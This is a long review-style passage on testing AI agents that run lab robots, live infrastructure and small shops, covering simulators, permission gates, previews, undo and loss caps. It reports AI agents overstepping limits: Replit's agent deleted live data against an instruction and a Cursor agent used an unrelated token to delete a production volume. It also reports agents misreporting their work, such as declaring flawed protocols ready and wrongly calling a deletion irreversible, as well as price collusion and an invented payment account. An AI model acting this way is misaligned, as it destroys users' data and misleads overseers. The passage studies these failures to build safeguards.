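The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, also passed on its third run, but its protocol never removed the seal from the plate, which would have spoiled the fluorescence reading. The twin did not detect the mistake because it models how plates move, and a sealed plate moves just like an open one. A researcher noticed the missing step, and the model then added it.

Hsu and colleagues also tested whether a model could find such errors without a simulator. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a flawed plan that left two plates in the plate reader at once. When asked to review its work, the model found the conflict and moved the first plate, then found that this plate now blocked a transfer point and moved it again. It then reported that the protocol was ready, but the protocol still pushed plates into closed machines and turned some plates the wrong way round. This was one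 model on one protocol, but it shows why a model's approval of its own work is a poor substitute for a simulated run.

Corrections can also damage a protocol. In the planning stage, where models revised volumes and steps without a simulator, some models changed correct actions or scaled volumes to impractical levels. PRISM therefore has a researcher review the protocol after the last correction.

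The team then ran a PCR protocol on the real instruments, with no human help between steps. The test wells glowed strongly, the control wells stayed at baseline, and the readings agreed with those from the same experiment done by hand. A generated protocol can therefore run from start to finish and give valid data, but one successful run is not enough to estimate how often protocols that pass the simulator would fail on the instruments.

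### Liquids and reagents

Delley and colleagues' digital twin tracks how much liquid there is but doesn't simulate how it flows. Their experiments with dye and water show what this approach misses.

In one experiment, the twin rejected an agent's plan to lower eight pipette tips into a trough because the tips span at least 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long. The agent mixed the liquid with seven tips instead, which came out coated with concentrated dye. The dye later washed into the wells and added 4.9 microlitres, or about 41%, to the intended 12. The eighth tip had stayed dry and delivered the right amount, but it looked faulty because its readings were lower than the others. The agent found the cause by repeating the test with a different tip kept dry. The low reading moved to that tip.

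In another experiment, each of 11 steps should have halved the concentration of each dye. In the first attempt, most of the dyes were diluted by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5 per step. At a factor of 1.5, the last well would be diluted about 86-fold instead of 2,048-fold, leaving it about 24 times too strong. The agent suspected poor mixing. A human operator watched the video from the side and saw that the tips were at the very bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled and some tips pressed against the floor and became partly blocked. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixing over the full depth brought the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

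Both faulty protocols were physically possible and had passed the simulated run. A more detailed simulator might predict wet tips or settling dye, but only if someone had thought to model them. Air bubbles also caused trouble when tips drew from nearly empty wells, and the agent learned to leave more liquid in the wells.

Some liquid behaviour is predictable after calibration. In *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an agent measured how liquid moved through the tubing of a photochemistry platform and used the results to predict when later packets of liquid would arrive. In 12 new tests lasting 5 to 10 minutes each, the predictions were off by less than 1.4 seconds. The tests used a single solvent and involved no reaction.

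Chemistry is harder to check in advance. A digital twin may record that a tube holds 50 microlitres of enzyme, but not that the enzyme was left at room temperature overnight. The usual safeguard is a positive control, a well that should always react, but it reveals an inactive enzyme only after the run. For dangerous reactions, Delley and colleagues describe rules that reject hazardous combinations of reagents, but a trial run with dye and water cannot test those rules. Hsu and colleagues cite a benchmark in which even leading models missed critical laboratory hazards more than 30% of the time.

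### Permission for each command

A laboratory can require permission for every command or for a whole series of experiments. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, chose the first, stricter option for an experiment at Duke University that traps charged atoms and controls them with lasers. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 writes its own control scripts, but each request needs a token to reach the equipment. The token is a software permit tied to the exact contents of the request.

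The agent can get a token automatically. A program first screens the script for forbidden kinds of code. A simulator then runs the script and lists every operation it would perform, such as setting a voltage or firing a laser pulse. The program compares each operation with the operator's limits for the device and blocks the request if any value is too high. If the script uses a device without configured limits, or the simulator is unavailable, the request goes to a person.

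A person must always approve some actions, such as switching off the field that holds the atoms, which would lose all of them. The agent cannot perform others at all. The filter blocks any script that operates the oxygen valve, and the oven that supplies atoms is not connected to the agent.

The agent built a working set of calibration routines on the real trap with a few short prompts and some advice. In a separate test, the filter approved all 631 realistic calibration scripts, so it should rarely obstruct ordinary work. Wang and colleagues designed it to stop honest mistakes, and some scripts written to evade it got through.

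Several weaknesses could matter even with an honest agent:

- The simulated light detector always returns a count of zero. If a script's next action depends on the count, the simulator follows only one of the possible paths.
- The filter remembers approved scripts. If the operator later tightens a limit, an old script can still run until the operator clears its approval.
- The filter checks hardware limits only, so a script can respect all of them and still measure nothing useful.

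The last weakness was that the agent, while trying to cancel magnetic noise from the power lines, repeatedly declared itself finished after exhausting only one approach. A human operator had to redirect it and also found errors in its curve fitting that would have overstated the result. The same model answered most of the underlying questions correctly when the researchers asked them separately, so it had the knowledge but failed to apply it during the experiment.

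### Permission for a whole campaign

Approving every measurement takes time, and people who approve many requests may stop reading them closely. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) instead had a researcher approve the limits of a whole campaign of measurements. Their agent ran an instrument that separates a mixture by liquid chromatography and identifies its components by mass. Chemists had prepared 28 wells to test which of six oxidants best turned a starting material into a dye. The researcher approved the goal, the measurement method, the injection volume, the number of injections and the list of wells, and separately switched on the agent's access to the instrument. The agent then chose the order of measurements and interpreted the results.

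During the campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
| The campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 |
| The researcher had not yet enabled the agent | 1 |

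All 12 came in the first 52 minutes. Later, the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. Most of the refusals prevented wasted or conflicting work. The agent never requested an unapproved method or exceeded its injection limit, so the campaign did not test whether the software would have blocked either action.

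The injection limit could also be changed without a new approval. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface did not allow changes to an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the database. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, but a limit that someone can change outside the approval process protects less than it appears to. Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign, so it remains untested in real operation.

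The instrument produced usable data for 26 of the 28 wells. The agent flagged the other two as probable failed transfers, in which too little sample reached the instrument, and no check before the run had predicted them.

### Monitoring during the run

Bai and colleagues combined most of these checks in a laboratory that an agent partly sets up for itself. The agent, based on GPT-6 Astra, uses photographs, model numbers and device documentation to build a digital twin, plan the robots' movements and write any missing control software. It wrote a liquid-handling protocol of 236 commands for a real experiment that made quantum dots, which are tiny light-emitting crystals, and ran the protocol in the manufacturer's simulator. It then recorded a digital fingerprint of the file so that the laboratory's software would reject any version that did not match.

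During the run, the system recorded each device's state before every liquid-handling command and confirmed afterwards that nothing was still moving. It limited the robot arms' speed and used force sensors to trigger a protective stop on unexpected contact. Bai and colleagues argue that such limits must not depend on the model refusing a dangerous request, and cite tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed unsafe instructions.

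Sensors also made it possible to do some tasks that needed more precision than the twin could provide. The arm could carry a plate across the room using the twin alone, but inserting the plate into a tight holder required sub-millimetre accuracy. The robot lowered the plate until its sensors detected contact, shifted it sideways, and continued lowering it when the resistance fell.

Monitoring works only where the equipment reports what happened. Some devices failed without returning an error, so the agent could not tell failure from success. On the photochemistry platform, the cameras could not show how deep a needle should go into a vial, so an operator had to help set the depth.

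The failures in these studies mostly resulted in lost data and wasted reagents and time. They come from individual campaigns, which are too few to estimate how often agent-run laboratories have collisions, injuries or damaged instruments. Wang and colleagues plan a long unattended run with an incident log, which would be a better basis for an estimate.

The systems also differ in how much of their work took place on real equipment:

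| System | Shown on physical instruments | Simulated, replayed or planned |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | A complete PCR run | A longer cell-staining protocol, because the laboratory lacked a plate washer and a suitable microscope |
| Trapped-ion controller | Calibration and noise cancellation on one trap; control electronics, without ions, on another | Safe handling of scripts that branch on measurements |
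| PUDA | Use in several laboratories, without test figures | A simulator for checking protocols |
| Self-building laboratory | Quantum dots, photochemistry, loading a chromatography instrument, and printing and fitting a vial holder | Work across several workstations, and deliveries between floors of a building |
| Chromatography agent | Measurement of 28 wells | Choosing wells under a tight budget, using archived data |

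In the archived data, the chromatography agent typically found the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. When it was allowed enough injections to test all 28 wells, it tested them in sequence and reached the best one only at the 21st injection.

### The GPT-5 protein laboratory

The largest deployment here connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The goal was to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method makes proteins in a mixture of extracted cell machinery (the lysate), DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots prepared and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates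 over six rounds and cut the cost of the protein by 40%.

The scientific paper gives lower totals. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, report 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures, although their figures for the separate rounds add up to only 28,008 mixtures:

| Round | Plates | Mixtures | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without any experimental results |
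| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | It received the results of round 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Staff added reagents that it had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | It gained internet access, analysis software and more data; staff improved the DNA and lysate |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | The approach stayed similar |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | The team introduced a scoring rubric |

Before each plate ran, software checked that the design had the right layout, controls and number of replicates, and used only available reagents in allowed volumes. OpenAI says this prevented "paper experiments", which look plausible in text but are impossible for the robots to carry out. OpenAI does not report how many designs the software rejected, so readers cannot judge how often GPT-5 proposed something impossible.

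The valid designs still gave inconsistent results. Each mixture went into four wells, and in the early plates identical wells varied by more than 40% (the standard deviation as a share of the mean). GPT-5 criticised this variation in its laboratory notes. Staff tested the reagents by hand and found problems with precipitation and dispensing. They diluted some solutions so the dispenser could measure them more accurately, replaced one ingredient and made another more alkaline. The typical variation fell to 17%.

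People also prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials, bought new reagents, and redesigned the DNA and the lysate preparation after round 2. The large improvement in round 3 came after GPT-5 had received new tools and a paper describing the best previous method, and after staff had improved the ingredients. The experiment therefore shows what the combined system achieved, but not how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.

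The 40% figure is the drop in cost from $698 per gram, reported in the earlier paper by Olsen and colleagues, to $422 per gram. Smith and colleagues used the same ingredient prices, which makes the comparison fairer. But the $698 result came from another laboratory, so differences in materials or technique may account for part of the gap. OpenAI also notes that the project covered only one protein and one type of cell-free system.

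### Scoring the results

An evaluator can draw the wrong conclusion from a measurement even when the run goes to plan. In the GPT-5 project, protein yield depended on the container. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in small tubes that staff prepared by hand, but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates that the robots used. Another mixture produced 0.78 grams per litre in those plates, but in tubes its protein cost $466 per gram, compared with $422 for the cheapest mixture. Yields were probably higher in tubes because the reactions had better access to oxygen. An evaluator who looked only at the plate results could have discarded the mixture behind the project's headline result.

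The best-known dispute over results of this kind concerns the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mix powders and heat them in furnaces, and its software identifies the products by X-ray diffraction, in which a crystal's regular arrangement of atoms produces a pattern of peaks. In 2023, Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

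Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). They discussed 43 products, slightly more than the headline count, and concluded that none was a new material. They found the automated fitting of the diffraction patterns unreliable. They also argued that the predictions had ignored disorder, in which different elements randomly share the same positions in a crystal.

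Suppose the target has two metals in alternating positions. If the furnace produces a crystal with the same metals scattered at random, most of the peaks may look nearly the same, and the clearest difference may be that a few weak peaks are missing. Software that looks for a good overall fit can then report the target when the product is a known disordered compound. Leeman and colleagues thought this was likely for two-thirds of the claimed successes.

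The Berkeley team accepted that a person could fit the patterns better, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. The paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials". None of the checks before a run could have prevented the dispute, because the robots may have carried out every step correctly.

Independently identifying the product gives better protection. In the chromatography campaign, two of the oxidant systems used up nearly all the starting material but made little of the dye, so ranking conditions by how much starting material disappeared would have favored the wrong ones. The agent identified the dye from several kinds of evidence, and three chemists reviewed its reasoning. The team then made a pure sample of the dye by a known method and confirmed that it gave the same signals. In a separate analysis with the instrument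 maker's software, potassium permanganate was also the best oxidant by a wide margin. Three of the others gave between about 7% and 8% of its yield, and the measurement uncertainty of about 13% was too large to rank them.

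## Previewing and undoing changes to live infrastructure

The configuration of a database, server or network is data, so engineers can often preview the effects of a change, rehearse it on a staging copy, apply it in a transaction that takes effect only if checks pass, or undo it by restoring an earlier version. All four methods can work for agents too, but in the best-known accidents an agent reached the live system by a route that bypassed them.

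### Reading a preview

Terraform is a widely used program for managing cloud infrastructure, in which engineers describe the servers and databases they want in text files. Its plan command compares these files with what already exists and lists what Terraform would create, update, replace or delete. Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of machines, offers a server-side dry run. The server runs its normal checks on a request and returns the result it would have stored, without storing anything.

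Suppose a company asks an agent to cut costs, and the agent finds a database that uses only 120 of its 500 gigabytes of disk. The agent edits the file to request 200 gigabytes and runs the plan. Some cloud services can enlarge a database's disk but not shrink it, so Terraform can reach the new size only by deleting the database and creating another. In simplified form, the preview reads:

```
-/+ orders_database must be replaced
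      disk_size: 500 -> 200   # forces replacement

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Updating the database would have kept the company's orders, but its replacement starts empty. The plan command finishes without an error, so an agent that looks only for errors would go ahead. It would be safer to create a second, smaller database, copy the orders across, compare the two, switch the applications to the new database, and delete the old one last.

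Terraform can export its plan in a form that other programs can read, so engineers can write a rule that rejects any plan to delete or replace something that stores data. The rule works even if the agent misreads the preview.

An evaluator can test this arrangement with only a few hundred requests, some of which force a replacement, and measure two error rates. The first is how often the preview omits a change, which the evaluator finds by applying each plan to a disposable copy and comparing the result with the preview. The second is how often the agent proceeds, and the rule lets it, even though the preview listed the loss.

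### What previews miss

A preview describes the system at one moment and may be out of date when the agent acts on it. Suppose a plan made at 10:00 lists an unused database for deletion, a colleague starts storing orders in it at 10:05, and the agent carries out the plan at 10:20. Terraform rejects a saved plan if its own record of the infrastructure has changed since the plan was made, but that record does not include the rows in a database, so this check would not detect the new orders. The agent has to check the database again immediately before deleting it, or the deletion has to run only if the database is still empty.

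Some values don't exist until the change is made. For example, a new database gets a new network address, which Terraform's preview can only mark as "known after apply". If an application has the old address written into its code, it will stop working, and the preview won't show this.

Previews also miss most effects on other systems. A Kubernetes dry run ends before the server stores anything, so the programs that respond to stored changes never act. The server may therefore accept a dry-run request for 50 copies of a program when the machines have room for only 20. Kubernetes refuses the dry run if checking the request involves an outside program that is not declared free of side effects on dry runs.

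Many tools have no preview. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, an early design for software that carries out agents' actions, urged online services to offer dry runs so that users could approve a change before it happened. Previews are much needed because many tools make changes that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi catalogued 536 tools that agents can call, and of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in the least reversible of their five classes. These labels are drafts, and a reviewer who rated a sample of the tools with AI assistance agreed with only about half of the labels. In most of the disagreements, the reviewer rated the tool less reversible than its label did.

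### A preview that erased a database

In July 2026, a command that lists the differences between two versions of a database's structure destroyed a database. The command is part of Prisma, a tool programmers use to manage database structures. To make the comparison, it may need a shadow database, an empty scratch database in which it rebuilds the structure from a recorded history of changes. According to Prisma, the company behind the tool, each run begins by wiping the shadow database without asking for confirmation.

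An agent based on Claude Opus 5 was repairing a personal website's database when it gave the command the live database's address as the shadow database. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame") that this reset all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the outdated recorded history did not include them. The agent then told the developer what it had done. According to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases, the developer had granted the agent access to the live database, and most of the content was later recovered or rebuilt.

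A rule requiring approval for changes but not for comparisons would not have stopped this command. Using a separate test database would have stopped it if the agent had no password for the live one.

People make the same mistake. *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on a hosting company's forum, describes how a user with no automatic backups lost a live database to the same command. The post doesn't mention an agent. Prisma's documentation warns against using one address for both databases, but a warning did not prevent either loss. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) announced that version 8 of Prisma has no shadow database and no reset command, which removes the hazard even for users who haven't read the documentation.

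### Staging copies

A staging copy is a second version of the system with its own database and passwords. Commands actually run there, so their effects are real, unlike the effects a language model generates when it simulates a tool.

Tests on the copy can still be misleading if it holds much less data than the live system. A change to a table with 1,000 test rows may finish at once, while the same change to 500 million real rows locks the table for an hour and stops customers from ordering. Evaluators should rehearse on a copy of realistic size and record how long each change takes. They should also check that staging is separated from the live system, by running a script in staging that tries to reach the live system with every password the agent can find there and confirming that every attempt fails.

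In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent, which worked directly on the live database. Although he had told it to make no changes without permission, the agent deleted records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, then told him that the deletion could not be reversed. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. An agent can be wrong about what can be undone, so an evaluator should test recovery directly instead of asking the agent.

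Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company had started automatically separating development databases from live ones. He also promised staging environments, easier restoration from backups, and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss the code without changing it. A separate database protects the live data even if the agent disobeys an instruction like Lemkin's.

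### Transactions that depend on a check

Databases have long offered transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to a team of agents that repairs faults in cloud systems. One agent detects a fault, another diagnoses it, a third attempts a repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it fails.

STRATUS measures how badly off the system is with a severity score:

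$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

Here *A* is the set of active alerts, *V* the broken service commitments and *L* the unhealthy machines, and the weights reflect their importance. A repair may contain up to 20 commands, and no other agent can change the system during the repair. If the severity score is no higher after the repair than before, STRATUS keeps the repair. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, latest first. In one of the paper's examples, severity rises from 12 to 18 while programs move to other machines and then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, the agent installs a faulty version, severity rises from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

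Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on 13 faults in an emulated cloud, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Version of STRATUS | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Several attempts, each starting from the state the last one left | 3 of 13 |
| Several attempts, with undo after each failure | 9 of 13 |

Newer models would probably repair more faults on the first attempt. The comparison between the versions is the more lasting result, because it suggests that undo improves an agent's work as well as limiting its damage. The size of the benefit is uncertain because there were so few faults, and the 95% confidence interval for the full version runs from about 42% to 87%.

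On a second set of 18 faults, STRATUS repaired nine, eight of them by restarting the affected programs one by one. This worked because the injected faults vanished on restart, which was an artefact of the test. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults such as wrong settings or broken hardware.

Chen and colleagues also prove that severity never ends up higher than it started, but the proof assumes that undo always restores the earlier state exactly. To make this assumption hold, STRATUS blocks actions that it cannot reverse and makes some others reversible, for instance by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. They concede that their rules may not recognise every destructive command, and that perfect undo is difficult where applications keep their own data or deal with outside services.

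The score has two further problems. Severity can rise sharply during a repair, which may harm customers even if the repair later succeeds or the agent undoes it. The score also covers only what the alerts cover. If an agent deleted last year's invoices, there might be no alert and every machine would stay healthy, so the check would pass. Evaluators can test for this by planting harmful changes that leave the service running and counting how many pass the check.

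### Undo by snapshot and by compensation

Undo works either by restoring a snapshot, which is a saved copy of an earlier state, or by a compensating action such as a refund.

In 2024, GoEX offered ways to preview and undo an agent's changes. For a database, it could hold a transaction open until the user approved the result, which guaranteed a clean reversal but slowed other work. Alternatively, a language model could write a reverse command for each command. GoEX tested both commands on a small invented database in an isolated environment to check whether the reverse command cancelled the original. For actions that could not be undone, such as sending emails, it limited which services the agent could reach. Patil and colleagues describe the design but do not measure how often its undo worked.

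Undo can erase later work in a database just as it did in Waghmare and Sufi's files. They had a tool create a table, and another user then added a row to it. Undoing the tool's action by deleting the table also removed the user's row, but left the database looking exactly as it did before the tool acted. A test that compares only the first and last states would count this as a full recovery. The test has to include legitimate work done after the mistake and check that it survives. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with text files, a method that merged the versions kept later edits to separate paragraphs and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

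Restoring an agent's own memory to an earlier point can also lead it to repeat actions it has already taken. If the agent paid a supplier after that point, it no longer remembers the payment and may pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems meant to prevent such errors. ACRFence logs irreversible effects and checks the log after a restoration, so it relies on someone having correctly identified those effects. Planarian records a compensating action for each change to a remote system, which works only if such an action exists and succeeds.

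*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents cope with interruptions. Despite its name, most of its tests concern finishing a job correctly after a fault, without doing anything twice. In a typical case, an agent renews a subscription for 1,200 dollars. The payment service takes the money, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, so the customer pays twice if the agent tries again.

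In the main study, two small Llama models completed 84% of runs when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 47% of the cases that they could otherwise handle. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. The moment of the interruption made a large difference, as shown by the commercial models' recovery rates on four of the tasks:

| Method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change, before confirmation |
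|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Try again with a request label | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check what happened, then try again | 77% | 26% | 75% |

The request label, or idempotency key, lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. It helped little because most services in the benchmark did not support it. When Sah and colleagues added support for it to all 12 tasks in the test set, recovery rose from 33% to 97% and the duplicates disappeared. Buying a service that recognises repeated requests may therefore improve safety more than buying a better model.

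Half-finished changes remain the hardest to recover from. All the recoveries in the 26% came from one task, where the agent could see that a new version of a program was already running. In the others, a leftover lock file blocked the repair, part of an upload was invisible, or a half-built table did not match the database's own records. The benchmark used imitation services and did not test interruptions during the undo itself, and its 12 tasks are too few for precise rates.

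Some effects cannot be undone with any of these methods. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes a feature from the data-security company Rubrik that uses snapshots to reverse an agent's changes to files, databases and settings. Rubrik's head of AI warned that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that undoing outside effects such as payments and deletions was the rarest ability. Before a person approves an action, an agent can show them what recovery would involve. *POLAR* works out the recovery steps before the action runs, whereas STRATUS builds its list of steps as it goes.

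### When the backups went too

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the coding program Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment and found that a password did not match. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the command. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also erased the backups. The most recent copy Crane could use was three months old.

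Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited powers. Crane, who had created this one to manage web domains, says that every Railway token carried full powers. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab of Railway replies that narrower tokens existed, but that the setup process did not make the choice obvious and this token covered the whole account. In both versions, the token let an agent working in staging delete live data.

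Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it. The evidence that safeguards were missing is stronger, because Railway confirmed it. Railway's dashboard listed pending changes for review and allowed 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but its API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway already knew about this difference. In the forum thread *Postgress volume lost*, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that the recovery window applied only to the dashboard.

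The data had survived. Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Crane's announcement on 27 April that the company had recovered everything. In the meantime, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface and the backups.

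At PocketOS, a recovery drill would have succeeded through the dashboard but failed through the API. Evaluators therefore have to delete a disposable volume by every route open to the agent, using the agent's own credentials, and measure how much data they can recover and how long recovery takes. Recovery also depends on someone noticing the deletion in time, since a 48-hour recovery window will have closed by the third day.

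| Incident | Missing safeguard | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | A development database separate from the live one | The user rolled the database back |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A token limited to staging, and a delay on deletions through the programming interface | The host recovered the data within about three days |
| Personal website, July 2026 | A test database, with no agent access to the live one | The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content |

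Incident reports like these can reveal a missing safeguard, but they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar tasks agents completed without harm. Three losses would be alarming if agents had attempted 10,000 tasks, but would compare well with human engineers' record if they had attempted 100 million. The number of losses is also uncertain, since companies do not have to publish their accidents. Controlled tests can measure a failure rate, but not under live conditions. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that the evidence for practices such as rolling back agents' actions comes mainly from code repositories and test systems rather than live use.

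### Pumps, valves and power lines

Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, such as pumps in a waterworks or switches in a power grid. A dry run is much less informative here, because the controller can check a command without predicting how the equipment will respond.

Suppose an agent asks to close a valve on a pipe one kilometre long, in which water flows at 2 metres per second. The dry run confirms that the valve exists, that the agent may operate it and that "closed" is a permitted position. The danger is in the speed. When a valve stops moving water suddenly, the pressure rises by approximately

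$$\Delta p = \rho\, c\, \Delta v$$

where *ρ* is the density of water, *c* the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe and Δ*v* the change in flow speed. With a wave speed of 1,200 metres per second, the rise is 1,000 × 1,200 × 2 = 2.4 million pascals, about 24 times atmospheric pressure. This happens if the valve closes within about 1.7 seconds, the time a wave takes to travel along the pipe and back. Closing it over several minutes would be far gentler, but both commands end in the same permitted position. If the pipe bursts, reopening the valve does not repair it.

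Power grids pose a similar problem. When an operator disconnects a line, its current shifts to other lines almost at once and may overload them, and protective equipment may then disconnect those too. A preview that lists only the opened switch omits these effects. Engineers can calculate the flows in advance, but the results are only as accurate as their model of the grid at that moment.

Such models also become outdated as pumps wear and pipes narrow. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries published guidance on using AI in these systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance lists process models that drift over time and the bypassing of safety processes among the risks that operators must manage.

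If a simulation model has drifted from the real equipment, a command can pass in simulation but push the equipment past its limits, so engineers have to keep comparing predictions with sensor readings. Even a correct preview cannot guarantee a safe response, so the equipment also needs protection that the agent cannot switch off, such as a relief valve that opens at a set pressure. Engineers can test that valve with the agent disconnected.

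## Small live trials with real money and real counterparties

An agent that buys and sells depends on people, who haggle, complain, joke and sometimes lie in ways that are hard to simulate. A live trial exposes the agent to them while capping losses. Each trial may last days or months, so evaluators run only a few. They record every message, payment and tool call, and read the records closely.

### Capping the loss

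An evaluator can limit the agent's total budget, its choice of sellers, the size of each transaction and the period in which it may spend. Each limit leaves something open:

| Limit | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | Spending beyond a fixed sum | The agent wastes the whole sum |
| Permitted sellers | Payments to strangers | The agent buys the wrong goods from an approved seller |
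| Size per transaction | One very large mistake | The agent makes many small mistakes |
| Time window | Purchases after the trial | A subscription bought during the trial renews afterwards |

Suppose the laboratory agent may spend at most 50 dollars per order. A fault makes it reorder the same box of pipette tips every ten minutes from Friday at 6 p.m. until Monday at 8 a.m. It places 372 orders and spends 18,600 dollars without once breaking the limit. If *c* is the limit per transaction, *n* the permitted number of transactions and *B* the total budget, then

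$$\text{largest possible spend} = \min(n \times c,\; B)$$

With a limit of ten orders, the same fault would cost 500 dollars. With neither *n* nor *B*, the spending has no upper bound.

The limit on total spending also has to hold when the agent places several orders at once. If two sessions each start with a recorded balance of 60 dollars and each spends 50, the agent exceeds its budget by 40. Software can prevent this by reserving the money before each order, or the evaluator can use a prepaid card with no overdraft.

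A budget limits only what the agent pays out. The agent may also promise money, give goods away or run up fees for using the model, so the evaluator needs to limit those too.

### From a simulated shop to a real one

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has run both simulated and real shops. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes its first simulated vending machine, where each task was simple but agents' performance often deteriorated over long runs. In the second version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent runs the machine for a simulated year. Suppliers may try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000.

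Evaluators can also use a simulated shop to look safely for behaviour that would harm real customers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports a test in which three models ran competing machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. The models began to coordinate prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the price floor that it had itself proposed. On average, Claude Opus 5 ended with the most money, $11,182, which is not directly comparable with the $63,000 estimate because its shop had rivals on the same street.

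The real shop began as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how a Claude agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the company's messaging system for about a month. The experiment has since grown:

| | First phase | Second phase | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
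| Setting | One office | Offices in San Francisco, New York and London | A street-level shop in San Francisco |
| Result | It lost money | Loss-making weeks became rare | The balance fell from $100,000 to $60,000 in about five months |
| Human control | Andon Labs supplied and restocked the shop | A person checked every purchase | People review decisions about staff |

In the first phase, an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others did the same. The agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The steepest fall in the shop's value came from buying a large batch of cubes, which the agent then sold at a loss. It gave discount codes to people who asked. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, it announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but offered them again within days. For a time, it told customers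 to send payments to an account it had made up.

The designer of a simulation could include a customer who asks for a discount, but probably wouldn't think to include an office craze for metal cubes. An invented account number also matters more in a real shop, where a customer might pay a stranger. However, the errors are weak evidence of how often an ordinary shop would have such trouble, because Anthropic's employees tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could talk to it.

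The first shop was also only partly real. The agent's email tool could not send real emails, and Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler. At one point the agent invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, then told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic does not know what triggered this and acknowledges that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive. The test itself might therefore have partly caused the episode.

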